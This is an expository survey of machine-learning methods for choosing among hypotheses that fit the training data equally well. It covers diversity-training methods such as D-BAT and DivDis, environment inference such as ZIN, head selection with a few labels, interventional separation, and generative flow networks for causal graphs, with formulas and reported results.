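Lee and colleagues chose to make the heads' predictions independent because a head that always contradicts another relies on the same features. On these four images, D-BAT's penalty alone is lowest for the reversed head, and only the training labels rule it out. If the second model can tell target images from training images, as with the dark photographs, the labels no longer rule out the reversal, but the mutual information penalty does.

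But a similar trick can defeat DivDis. If half of the target photographs with each background are dark, a head that reverses the background rule only in dark photographs has zero mutual information with the background head, just as the animal head does.

A head that answers "cow" for every target image also has zero mutual information with any other head. DivDis therefore has a second penalty that compares each head's overall share of "cow" answers with an expected share $p(y)$, which the developer sets. The full objective is

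$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i\ne j} \mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}$ is the usual classification loss on the training labels and the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. In a small example with two-dimensional inputs, the heads first learned nearly the same rule, and their mutual information rose. It fell once they fitted the labels, and the heads then moved apart to rules based on different inputs.

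The heads share almost all of their weights, so a training step takes about twice as much compute as in ordinary training, mostly because it also processes a batch of target images. When Lee and colleagues applied this weight sharing to the method of Teney and colleagues, all of its models went back to relying on the digit in the collage task. DivDis with four heads learned to use the SVHN and Fashion-MNIST blocks (75.1% and 66.1%) but scored only 53.4% on CIFAR-10. Training 96 separate models with the gradient penalty gave better results on all three, without the unlabelled collages that DivDis used, in which the four blocks varied independently.

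### How often the hypotheses conflict

Pagliardini and colleagues object that, measured by mutual information, two models that disagree about everything have no diversity. In their example, the training points lie in two opposite quadrants of a plane, so either a horizontal or a vertical boundary separates the classes. The unlabelled points all lie in the other two quadrants, where these two boundaries always give opposite answers. With the horizontal boundary fixed as the first model, maximising disagreement selects the vertical one, while minimising mutual information selects a diagonal one between the two.

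In Lee and colleagues' version of this problem, the target points cover all four quadrants, so the horizontal and vertical rules agree on half of the points and are independent. Each penalty therefore works on the data it was designed for, but may not work on other data. If the target set in the cow and camel example contains only cows on sand and camels on grass, the animal and background heads are exact opposites, and DivDis penalises them as heavily as two identical heads. If the set contains all four combinations of animal and background equally often, D-BAT penalises the same two heads for agreeing on a cow on grass, where both are right.

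Neither penalty suits a target set in which the cue is still mostly reliable. Suppose 10% of the target images show an animal on its unusual background, and cows and camels are equally common among both the usual and the unusual pairings. The animal and background heads then have a mutual information of about 0.37 nats. Reducing it to zero while each head still predicts "cow" half the time would require the heads to disagree on half of the images, including many where the animal and background indicate the same label. D-BAT rewards disagreement on every target image.

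Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, define the mix rate as the share of target images on which the hypotheses conflict. Across six datasets, they found that DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, and that each did worse as the mix rate moved away from its best value. They also point out that DivDis does not reward confident answers. If two heads give every target image a 50% chance of being a cow, their predictions have no mutual information, and if half the images are expected to be cows, the heads also avoid the second penalty.

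### Results with a complete correlation

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on their own versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, which had no minority groups. For CelebA, they chose new pairs of label and cue. They used the original validation images or sentences, without their labels, as target data. They trained two heads with DivDis, then used 16 labelled target examples to choose one.

| Worst-group accuracy (label / cue) | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
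|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird / background) | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA (open mouth / lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA (attractive / smiling) | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA (wavy hair / high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA (heavy makeup / big lips) | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI (relation / negation word) | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis beat group DRO by 7 to 52 points on five of the six tasks. Group DRO scored 47.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 7.0% for ERM, but its average accuracy was only 55.6%, little better than guessing.

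DivDis also had the advantage of training on the target images. On Waterbirds, a plain ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, and two models with the gradient penalty reached 33.4%. Using target labels to choose between the two members of the plain ensemble raised its score only to 36.0%, evidently because neither network had learned to recognise the birds well. Most of DivDis's gain must therefore come from training the heads to differ on the target images.

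Wavy hair is the exception, because ERM already reached 71.9% there, which suggests that ordinary training had mostly learned the hair rather than the cheekbones. Training a second head to use a different rule then offers little benefit. It may do harm if hair and cheekbones are related in the target photographs, because the two correct heads would not be independent.

Lee and colleagues stacked MNIST digits with CIFAR photographs and varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training images. The photograph determined the intended label, and the target images paired digits and photographs at random. When the correlation was complete, DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy on the target images, while ERM, Just Train Twice and group DRO did no better than chance. The gap closed as they weakened the correlation.

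D-BAT's main experiments also used two models. Pagliardini and colleagues tried unlabelled images from the test distribution and unlabelled images from a different distribution. The table shows results for whichever of the two models had higher accuracy on labelled validation data.

| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, images from test distribution | ERM | D-BAT, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
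| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Digit and car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

The first three datasets have a complete correlation in training. For these, the validation images had a random colour or digit, so the labelled images used for selection could reveal which model had learned the intended feature. (The second pair of scores for coloured digits comes from an easier task with only half of the digits.)

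The unlabelled data need not contain the classes being distinguished. For cars and trucks, D-BAT used unlabelled images of digits stacked with photographs of frogs, cats and other things. A frog is neither a car nor a truck, but a second model that must contradict the digit has to rely on another feature. This worked well for clothing, but for cars and trucks it gave a gain of only 8 points, compared with 23 points from test-like images.

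### Results on less artificial data

The other three D-BAT datasets were not designed to have a complete correlation. Waterbirds still contained counterexamples, and its score in that table is ordinary accuracy on a test set with balanced backgrounds, so it can't be compared with the worst-group scores. The improvement was under three points on Waterbirds and within the variation between runs on Office-Home, which tests whether a classifier trained on clip art and product images recognises everyday objects in photographs.

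Both methods did much better on Camelyon17, where the test images come from a new hospital. D-BAT improved on ERM by about 13 points with unlabelled images from the test hospital and by 8.5 points with unlabelled images from a different one. DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also use unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the paper that released the unlabelled data, and DivDis normally uses 16 target labels to choose a head, so the comparison may slightly favour DivDis.

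A chest X-ray experiment tests a naturally occurring cue more directly. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis to recognise a collapsed lung and measured its performance separately for patients with and without a chest drain. For patients without a drain, the AUROC rose from 0.717 with ERM to 0.737. For those with a drain, it was almost unchanged (0.904 and 0.902). This modest improvement required target data in which half of the images showed a drain. To assemble such a set, someone had to know about the cue and which images contained it.

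DivDis did poorly on the original CelebA task (blond hair / gender), with a worst-group accuracy of 55.0% with or without group labels for tuning. Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure did much better with those labels, but fell to 40.6% and 24.4% without them. On Waterbirds, DivDis was close to Just Train Twice when both had group labels (85.6% against 86.7%) and well ahead when neither did (81.0% against 62.5%).

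A low mix rate may explain part of the CelebA result. If blond men are as rare among the target photographs as in training, the predictions of a correct hair classifier and a correct gender classifier are not independent, and DivDis penalises that dependence. Just Train Twice can make use of the blond men in the training set, whereas DivDis treats their labels like any others.

### Finding images to disagree on

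Both D-BAT and DivDis need unlabelled images in which the features that are correlated in the training set do not always occur together. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that the best learning algorithm depends on which unlabelled images are available. Scimeca and colleagues generate the images instead of collecting them. They train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on the training set with the correlated features. At certain stages of its training, the model generates new combinations of features, as a cow on sand would be if the training set showed cows only on grass. Ensembles trained to disagree on these synthetic images were about as diverse as ensembles that used collected images.

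*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca et al., 2024) encourages models to disagree on the training examples that are hardest for the ensemble, so it needs no extra images. Like Just Train Twice, this method can expose a cue only if the training set contains exceptions to it.

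## What extra information is needed to find the right hypothesis?

Training for disagreement can give a developer both an animal classifier and a background classifier, but the developer cannot tell from the training labels which one to use. Choosing between them takes extra information, such as a label for a cow on sand, a record of where each photograph came from, or an assumption about which kind of cue to trust.

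### Two worlds with the same data

The same limit can apply when both cues have exceptions. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show this with coloured images of the digits 0 and 1, whose shape and colour each predict a binary label imperfectly. The images come from two environments (sources with different statistics), but there is no record of which environment each image came from.

In one possible world, the label depends on the shape, and the colour follows the label at a rate that differs between environments. In the other, shape and colour swap roles.

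| | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape world, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Shape world, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Colour world, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Colour world, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either world, environments pooled | 75% | 85% |

The pooled data are identical in both worlds. Both cues match the label in 63.75% of images, only the shape in 11.25%, only the colour in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. A learner that sees only images and labels therefore cannot tell which world it is in. If it also knew which environment each image came from, it could look for the cue that is equally reliable in both environments.

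Lin and colleagues prove that, for any such mixture of environments, some other process would generate the same data but make a different set of features the stable ones. They also constructed both cases and trained several methods in each. In the test images, the spurious cue matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Knows the environments | Test accuracy, shape world | Test accuracy, colour world |
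|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

ERM (empirical risk minimisation) relied mostly on colour in both worlds, presumably because colour matches the label more often in training. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) uses an ordinary network to infer the environments, and it works when that network has learned the spurious cue. The network does learn the spurious cue in the shape world, but in the colour world it learns the correct one, and EIIL then stops using it. Just Train Twice relies on a similar assumption. Only IRM (invariant risk minimisation), which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every environment, did reasonably well in both worlds, and it was given the environment labels.

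*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the error of a learner that can only observe. Suppose two causal models fit everything the learner could ever observe but predict different outcomes for half of the changes an experimenter could make. However the learner uses its observations, under at least one of the two models it will be wrong, on average, about at least a quarter of all the changes the experimenter could make. More observations of the same kind do not lower this bound.

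### Using records of time or place

Environment labels are often missing, but many datasets record when or where each example was collected. The ZIN method uses such auxiliary information to construct environments. It learns a function that assigns each example to one of $K$ environments from the auxiliary information alone, and it measures how unstable a set of features $\Phi$ is across them by

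$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ R_k(\omega, \Phi) - R_k(\omega_k, \Phi) \big],$$

where $R_k$ is the loss in environment $k$, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all the environments, and $\omega_k$ is one fitted to environment $k$ alone. If the features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, separate classifiers bring no benefit and the sum is zero. The method searches for the split that makes the sum largest while training the features and the shared classifier to keep it small.

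This works only if the auxiliary information meets two conditions. It must add no information about the label once the intended features are known, and it must allow some split of the data in which each spurious cue changes its relation to the label. Splitting the data by the label violates the first condition. The cow and camel photographs violate the second if every cow stands on grass in every region and year, because the background is then as stable as the intended features. A record of where each photograph was taken therefore helps only if cows stand on sand in at least one of those places.

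Lin and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, where the task was to recognise smiling and the cue was gender. The auxiliary information was other annotations, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. With one annotation, the worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ERM. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which used the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

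In a satellite task, ZIN did less well when the first condition failed. The models learned to recognise types of land cover outside Africa and were tested in Africa. ERM scored 58.3%. ZIN scored 66.1% with latitude and longitude as the auxiliary information but 62.5% with climate data. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score to climate itself helping to predict land cover. EIIL scored 64.8% without any auxiliary information, so its assumption about the ordinary network apparently held here.

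### How the unlabelled images affect disagreement training

DivDis and D-BAT get their extra information from unlabelled target images. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues tested how much the choice of those images matters. They describe an unlabelled set by its spurious ratio, the share of images on which the spurious cue gives the right answer, which equals one minus the mix rate of Daniels and colleagues. The ratio is 0.5 in a balanced set and 0 in a reversed set, such as one where every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass.

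They first returned to the two-dimensional problem in which the training points fit both a horizontal and a vertical boundary. Here the vertical one is right, and the first model has learned the horizontal one. If the second model trains with the DivDis penalty and the unlabelled set has spurious ratio $r$, its boundary lies at an angle of

$$\beta(r) = 90^\circ - \arctan\!\left(\frac{1-2r}{1-r}\right)$$

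to the horizontal. A balanced set gives 90°, the correct answer. At $r = 0.25$ the angle is about 56°, and a reversed set gives the 45° diagonal that Pagliardini and colleagues objected to. D-BAT finds the vertical boundary in that case, but with a balanced set it returns the horizontal boundary with its labels swapped, which gets the training data wrong. (The proof assumes that the models give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so that a single agreement costs D-BAT an infinite penalty.)

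Small convolutional networks behaved similarly on the stacked MNIST-CIFAR images. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the set's ratio moved away from each method's best, and adjusting the penalty strength did not make up for the drop. Both methods' accuracy fell towards chance as the ratio approached 1, since the target images then resemble the training images.

The differences were much smaller on a version of CelebA in which gender predicts hair colour perfectly in training. The DivDis version in this table trains its models one after another, as D-BAT does.

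| Average test accuracy | Reversed (0) | Balanced (0.5) | As in training (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis, sequential | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

DivDis did best on balanced data, as it did in the tests by Daniels and colleagues. On reversed data, where D-BAT did best in those tests, the two methods tied here. The wrong penalty can therefore lower performance by almost nothing or by as much as 30 points. A developer who doesn't know the cue can't measure the ratio, so choosing a penalty already assumes something about the answer.

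### Architecture, pretraining and the number of hypotheses

Benoit and colleagues prove that having many diverse hypotheses does not guarantee that one of them is right. Suppose the training data leave open the labels of four target photographs, two of cows on sand and two of camels on grass. There are eight ways to label them with an even number of cows, and any two of these labellings differ on at least two photographs. The correct labelling is one of the eight. Seven classifiers could adopt the other seven, so that no two agreed on more than half of the photographs and none labelled more than two correctly. In general, the same construction allows $2n - 1$ such classifiers for $n$ target photographs.

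Real networks do not choose labellings arbitrarily. To check how natural the discovered rules were, the team relabelled CIFAR-10 images according to each rule, trained two new networks on those labels and measured how often the two agreed on unseen images. Agreement was 0.82 for D-BAT's rules and 0.81 for DivDis's, close to the 0.83 for the intended classes and well above the 0.63 for random labels. The methods had therefore found rules that networks learn easily, but those rules scored only 60% and 57% on the intended task.

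The choice of network therefore matters a lot. On Waterbirds with a complete correlation and on Office-Home, switching from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered performance by 10 to 20 points. No combination was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to the best choice, since the network with the highest ImageNet score did significantly worse than the best one in every case.

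Adding more hypotheses did not close the gap. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with either two or five models, and DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. With 64 heads, DivDis got worse. Teney and colleagues did benefit from more models on their collages, but each collage contained four useful images, too many for two models to cover. A third hypothesis is less useful on datasets with one intended feature and one known cue.

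Which network works best also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues took two rules for labelling CIFAR-10 that both matched the intended labels throughout the training set, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and one that a ResNet-18 tends to learn. The researchers then trained D-BAT with unlabelled images in which only one of the rules was reversed.

| Rule reversed in the unlabelled images | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
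|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's preferred rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet's preferred rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT's first model learns whichever rule its architecture is biased towards, and the second model learns the intended rule only if the two rules give different answers on the unlabelled images. A developer would have to know which shortcut the first model will learn to collect suitable images.

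These accuracies are all for the best hypothesis in each set, which the experimenters identified using the true test labels. A developer choosing without those labels could pick a less accurate one.

### Diversity losses in language models

The tests so far used images. In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried to make networks learn different features without target data, first in images and then in language models. One method trains networks in successive rounds by projected gradient descent, which forces each update back into an allowed set. Networks from later rounds held substantially more information about the CIFAR images in their middle layers than networks from early rounds. However, an ensemble trained this way did no better on data from a new distribution than an ensemble of independently trained networks.

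A more successful method penalises two networks for treating the same pairs of examples as similar, which a statistic called centred kernel alignment (CKA) can measure. A linear classifier that Yunis trained on the features of the resulting image networks was substantially more accurate on new data than one trained on the features of independent networks.

This gain in image networks did not carry over to language models. No variant of the CKA penalty gave lower loss on unfamiliar text than an ensemble of independently trained models. Three other approaches also made no significant difference. One penalised the models for making correlated predictions, and the other two gave some words more weight in training, depending on whether earlier models had predicted them wrongly or confidently (with low entropy). These experiments measured prediction of text in general, so they don't show whether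 a diversity loss could stop a language model from relying on a particular cue.

### Choosing a head with a few labels

Suppose training has produced a good animal head and a good background head. Lee and colleagues propose three ways to choose between DivDis heads, and two of them use a few labels from the target data.

The first is to label the images the heads disagree on most. For each target image $x$, the method adds up the differences between the heads' predictions, $\sum_{i \ne j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$. An annotator labels the $m$ images with the highest totals, and the developer keeps the head that labels the most of them correctly. A cow on sand scores high and a cow on grass scores close to zero, so the annotator labels images that can separate the heads. The method could work less well if the most disputed images are not typical, for instance if many of them are damaged or hard even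 for the annotator.

The second way is to label images at random. This wastes labels on images that every head classifies correctly, but the annotator can finish before training begins. On MNIST-CIFAR, labeling one image that the heads disagreed on was enough to pick the better head, while random selection needed about 32 labels.

For random labels there is also a guarantee. Let $N$ be the number of heads, $\Delta$ the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best, and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of picking the wrong one. The required number of labels is

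$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}.$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that one head's measured error is off by more than $\Delta/2$ by $2\exp(-m\Delta^2/2)$. If no head's measured error is off by that much, the best head has the lowest measured error. Adding the bounds for all $N$ heads and setting the total equal to $\delta$ gives the formula.

| Heads | Gap between the best two | Random labels for 95% confidence |
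|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 points | 36 |
| 20 | 50 points | 54 |
| 2 | 10 points | 877 |
| 2 | 5 points | 3,506 |

Adding heads requires few extra labels because $N$ appears inside a logarithm, but halving the gap quadruples the number of labels needed. The gap is small when the cue is mostly reliable in the target data. For example, if only 5% of the target images have an unusual background, a head that perfectly identifies the animal and one that perfectly identifies the background differ by 5 points in accuracy.

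The bound is conservative in such a clean case. A single correctly labelled image on which two perfect heads disagree is enough to tell them apart, and 59 randomly chosen labelled images would include at least one such image with 95% probability. Choosing images on which the heads disagree would reduce the number of labels needed to one.

Lee and colleagues also compared how many labels different methods need on Waterbirds and CelebA with complete correlations. DivDis with four target labels beat two alternatives that had 128. One added the labelled images to ordinary training, and the other retrained the last layer on them. Neither used the unlabelled target images that DivDis trained on, so part of the saving in labels comes from that extra data.

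### Looking at what each head uses

The third way needs no target labels. It uses Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the image regions that influenced a prediction. On a MNIST-CIFAR training image where both heads gave the same correct answer, one head's heatmap highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the photograph. Anyone who knew that the photograph was supposed to determine the label could choose the second head from that single image. Lee and colleagues suggest that software could automate the comparison where a dataset already has outlines of the relevant objects.

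Here the extra information is a person's knowledge of the task. The method also needs the intended feature and the cue to occupy different parts of the image, as they do by construction in MNIST-CIFAR. A heatmap would be much less useful if the cue were the colour of the digit or the tint of a whole tissue slide. Delzer and Bender's heatmap clusters gave no usable groups for blond hair, which suggests that ordinary photographs can be difficult too.

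### Reweighting the whole ensemble

Choosing one head based on a single label is risky if the label might be wrong. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) describes HyRe, which keeps every member of an ensemble and adjusts its weight. All $K$ members start with weight $1/K$. HyRe uses labels for a few target examples, chosen at random or by how much the members disagree, and gives more weight to members that do well on those examples. The final prediction is the weighted average of the members' predictions.

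The paper interprets this as generalised Bayesian inference, which usually replaces the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data with the exponential of minus its loss:

$$w_k \propto \frac{1}{K} \exp\Big(-\sum_{(x,y)} \ell(f_k, x, y)\Big).$$

For classification, HyRe counts each error as a loss of 1. With this loss, one labelled cow on sand would move the weights of an animal classifier and a background classifier from 0.5 each to 0.73 and 0.27. Three such labels would move them to 0.95 and 0.05. If one of the three labels were wrong, the animal classifier's weight would still be 0.73.

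The loss does not need a gradient, so a developer can use whatever measure of performance matters for the task. Updating the weights takes one pass through the ensemble and no retraining. HyRe uses ensembles that share most of their computation, so the total computation is close to that of a single network. But the result is always an average of the existing members, so if all of them classify images by the background, no choice of weights will produce a classifier that recognizes the animal.

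### Adapting without labels

When no labels are available after deployment, test-time adaptation can adjust a model using the unlabelled inputs it receives. It usually does this by minimising the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class. But a confident prediction does not identify the right rule. If the animal classifier gives a cow in the desert a 99% chance of being a cow and the background classifier gives it a 99% chance of being a camel, both predictions have the same entropy.

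In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem by running an existing method, DeYO, five times on heavily blurred ImageNet photographs, one photograph at a time, changing only the random seed. Final entropy varied only from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The most accurate run had the second-highest entropy, so picking the run with the lowest entropy would have missed it.

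Their method adapts $K$ copies of the model together. The copies share all their weights except those of the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. For a batch of inputs $X$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell(X; \theta_i) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K),$$

where $\theta_i$ contains the normalisation weights of copy $i$, $\ell$ is the entropy loss, and $\Omega$ is meant to be lower when the copies differ. The team tried several versions of $\Omega$, including one that rewards different predictions. The version that helped most penalises copies whose losses respond to the same changes in the input, much like the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues. (The printed formula for it has a minus sign that would reward similar responses, contrary to the description.) The system then averages the predictions of all the copies.

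On corrupted ImageNet images, Shamsi and colleagues report gains over the best earlier methods of 3–4% when several kinds of corruption occurred together, 2–3% when images arrived one at a time, and 1–2.5% when the mix of classes changed. With single images, just averaging several adapted copies improved a vision transformer by 2.2 points over DeYO, so a large part of that gain may not depend on the diversity penalty. Averaging also makes the result less sensitive to one unlucky run, but it adds no evidence about which copy is right. Corruption also differs from spurious correlation, because blur and noise make every feature harder to see, while a spurious cue stays easy to see and is wrong.

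### The smallest change that separates two explanations

All of these ways of choosing take the target data as they come. A developer who can alter an input deliberately doesn't have to wait for a cow to walk onto sand. Khanzadeh and colleagues ask how small a change is enough to make two causal models give different answers. They call a change an intervention and let its cost $c(q)$ grow with the number of variables that it moves away from their observed values. The separation cost of two models $P$ and $P'$ is then

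$$k(P, P') = \min_{q \,:\, A_P(q) \ne A_{P'}(q)} c(q),$$

where $A_P(q)$ is the answer that $P$ gives after intervention $q$.

Suppose a photograph shows a cow on grass with a watermark that usually accompanies cows, and the developer can replace the background, the watermark, or both. Separating a rule that classifies by the animal from one that classifies by the background takes one replacement, such as sand for grass. A third rule outputs "camel" only if the background and the watermark are both typical of camels. It still outputs "cow" after either replacement alone, as the animal rule does, so separating these two rules takes both replacements.

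Their method, Interventional Separation Selection, starts with every candidate model that fits the observations and repeats three steps:

1. Find the cheapest allowed intervention on which two surviving candidates disagree.
2. Carry it out on the real system and observe the answer.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted a different answer.

The procedure stops when no intervention up to a chosen cost $R$ separates any of the remaining candidates. If the true model was among the original candidates, every remaining one must now agree with it on all allowed interventions up to that cost. In the example, an expert who still sees a cow after the first replacement rules out the background rule. The other two rules agree on all single replacements, so the procedure can certify their behaviour up to a cost of 1 without identifying which is right. To certify it up to a cost of 2, the developer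 would have to replace both the background and the watermark.

When each intervention gives a yes-or-no answer and the candidates fall into $C$ distinguishable groups, any procedure needs at least $\log_2 C$ interventions in the worst case to identify the right group. Finding a suitable intervention can also be slow. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists within a given cost is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The search is manageable, however, if each intervention can change only a few variables.

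The researchers tried the method on images of three coloured digits in which each digit's hue tracked its size. Convolutional networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out ones. After edits to a single digit, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which hue-based labels disagreed with them. The researchers then used the method to find out what each network was responding to. In this audit, the candidates were possible descriptions of the network, and the network itself was the real system. Certification took an average of 13.6 edits per image. The audit can show that a network relies on hue, but someone still has to know that it should rely on shape.

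The guarantee holds only if the true description is among the candidates. In one test, a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. The procedure could then issue invalid certificates for interventions on that unit without warning. A further check with twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the invalid certificates.

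## How do generative flow networks represent many explanations?

The procedure of Khanzadeh and colleagues starts from a list of every explanation that fits the observations. For many problems, that list is too long to write out. Five variables already allow 29,281 different diagrams of which variables influence which, and the number grows faster than exponentially as variables are added. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is a neural network that represents such a collection without listing it. It builds explanations step by step and learns to produce each one with probability proportional to a given score. Samples from a well-trained GFlowNet should include the best-supported explanations often and weaker ones occasionally.

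### Sampling in proportion to a score

Suppose a small survey finds that people who exercise more also sleep longer, and that only three explanations are possible: exercise lengthens sleep, longer sleep leads people to exercise more, or the two are unrelated and the pattern is due to chance. If these explanations have scores of 4, 4 and 2, a GFlowNet should return them with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which are the scores divided by their total of 10.

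A method that maximises the score would return one of the first two explanations and never the third. Its average score would be 4, whereas the GFlowNet's would be $0.4 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 2 = 3.6$. The GFlowNet's average is lower because it also samples the third explanation.

*Trajectory balance* (2022) compares a generative flow network to water running through pipes. Each partly built object is a state, and each building step is an action that leads to the next state. A trajectory $\tau = (s_0 \to s_1 \to \dots \to s_n = x)$ starts at an empty state $s_0$ and ends at a finished object $x$. Water enters at $s_0$, divides at every state, and should leave at each finished object in an amount equal to the object's score $R(x)$. The total flow $Z$ is then the sum of all the scores.

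The forward policy $P_F(s' \mid s)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. The backward policy $P_B(s \mid s')$ runs the other way. Given a state, it assigns a probability to each state that could have come just before it. Whitammer and colleagues require the two policies to agree along every trajectory, a condition they call trajectory balance:

$$Z \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) = R(x) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t).$$

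The left side is the amount of water that takes this route, and the right side is the part of $R(x)$ that the backward policy assigns to it. This condition is enough to make the probability of producing $x$ equal to $R(x)/Z$. When both sides are summed over all routes to $x$, the left side becomes $Z$ times that probability, and the right side becomes $R(x)$ because the backward probabilities of those routes sum to 1.

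Training minimises the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TB}}(\tau) = \left( \ln \frac{Z_\theta \prod_t P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}; \theta)}{R(x) \prod_t P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t; \theta)} \right)^2.$$

The network learns $Z_\theta$ along with the policies, so nobody has to add up the scores beforehand.

In the sleep example, each explanation can be built in only one way, in a single step, so $P_B = 1$. Suppose the network has the correct total of 10 but strongly favours the first explanation.

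| Explanation | Score | Target | Current policy | Log error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise lengthens sleep | 4 | 0.4 | 0.90 | $\ln(10 \times 0.9/4) \approx 0.81$ | 0.66 |
| Sleep increases exercise | 4 | 0.4 | 0.05 | $\ln(10 \times 0.05/4) \approx -2.08$ | 4.32 |
| Chance | 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | $\ln(10 \times 0.05/2) \approx -1.39$ | 1.92 |

A positive error means the policy produces the explanation too often, and a gradient step lowers its probability. A negative error has the opposite effect. All three errors are zero when the probabilities reach 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

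Two earlier losses, flow matching and detailed balance, compare the flow only between neighbouring states. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021), in *GFlowNet Foundations*, point out that they need many updates to carry a surprising score from the end of a trajectory back to its first steps. Trajectory balance corrects every step at once, but its gradients can vary more from sample to sample, especially when trajectories are long.

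### From scores to causal graphs

The score turns a GFlowNet into a tool for Bayesian inference if it equals the prior probability of a hypothesis $h$ times the likelihood of the data $D$:

$$R(h) = P(h)\,P(D \mid h), \qquad Z = \sum_h P(h)\,P(D \mid h) = P(D).$$

The target $R(h)/Z$ is then the posterior, so if the training set has no cow on sand, even a perfect GFlowNet would only reproduce the prior odds between the background and animal rules.

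Causal graphs are the most thoroughly tested case. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. No path of arrows may lead back to its starting point. Different graphs can fit the same observations equally well. For exercise $E$ and sleep $S$,

$$P(E)\,P(S \mid E) = P(S)\,P(E \mid S),$$

so a graph with the arrow $E \to S$ can describe exactly the same joint distributions as one with $S \to E$. Graphs that observations cannot distinguish in this way form a Markov equivalence class. The two graphs still disagree about an experiment. If researchers made a random half of the volunteers exercise more, only the first graph would predict a change in sleep. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, warns that picking one such model arbitrarily could lead to unsafe decisions, and argues for keeping track of the uncertainty among them.

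*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) introduces DAG-GFlowNet, a GFlowNet for this task. It starts from a graph with no arrows and at each step either adds one or stops. A mask blocks any arrow that is already there or that would complete a cycle. In the sleep example, the correct policy stops at the empty graph with probability 0.2 and adds each of the two possible arrows with probability 0.4. After adding an arrow, it has to stop, because the reverse arrow would create a cycle.

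Every state here is a finished graph, so the researchers could use a simple form of detailed balance. The water leaving at graph $G$ must equal its score. If $F(G)$ is the flow through $G$, then $F(G)\,P_F(\text{stop} \mid G) = R(G)$. The flow between $G$ and a graph $G'$ with one more arrow must also be the same in both directions, $F(G)\,P_F(G' \mid G) = F(G')\,P_B(G \mid G')$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

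$$R(G')\,P_B(G \mid G')\,P_F(\text{stop} \mid G) = R(G)\,P_F(G' \mid G)\,P_F(\text{stop} \mid G').$$

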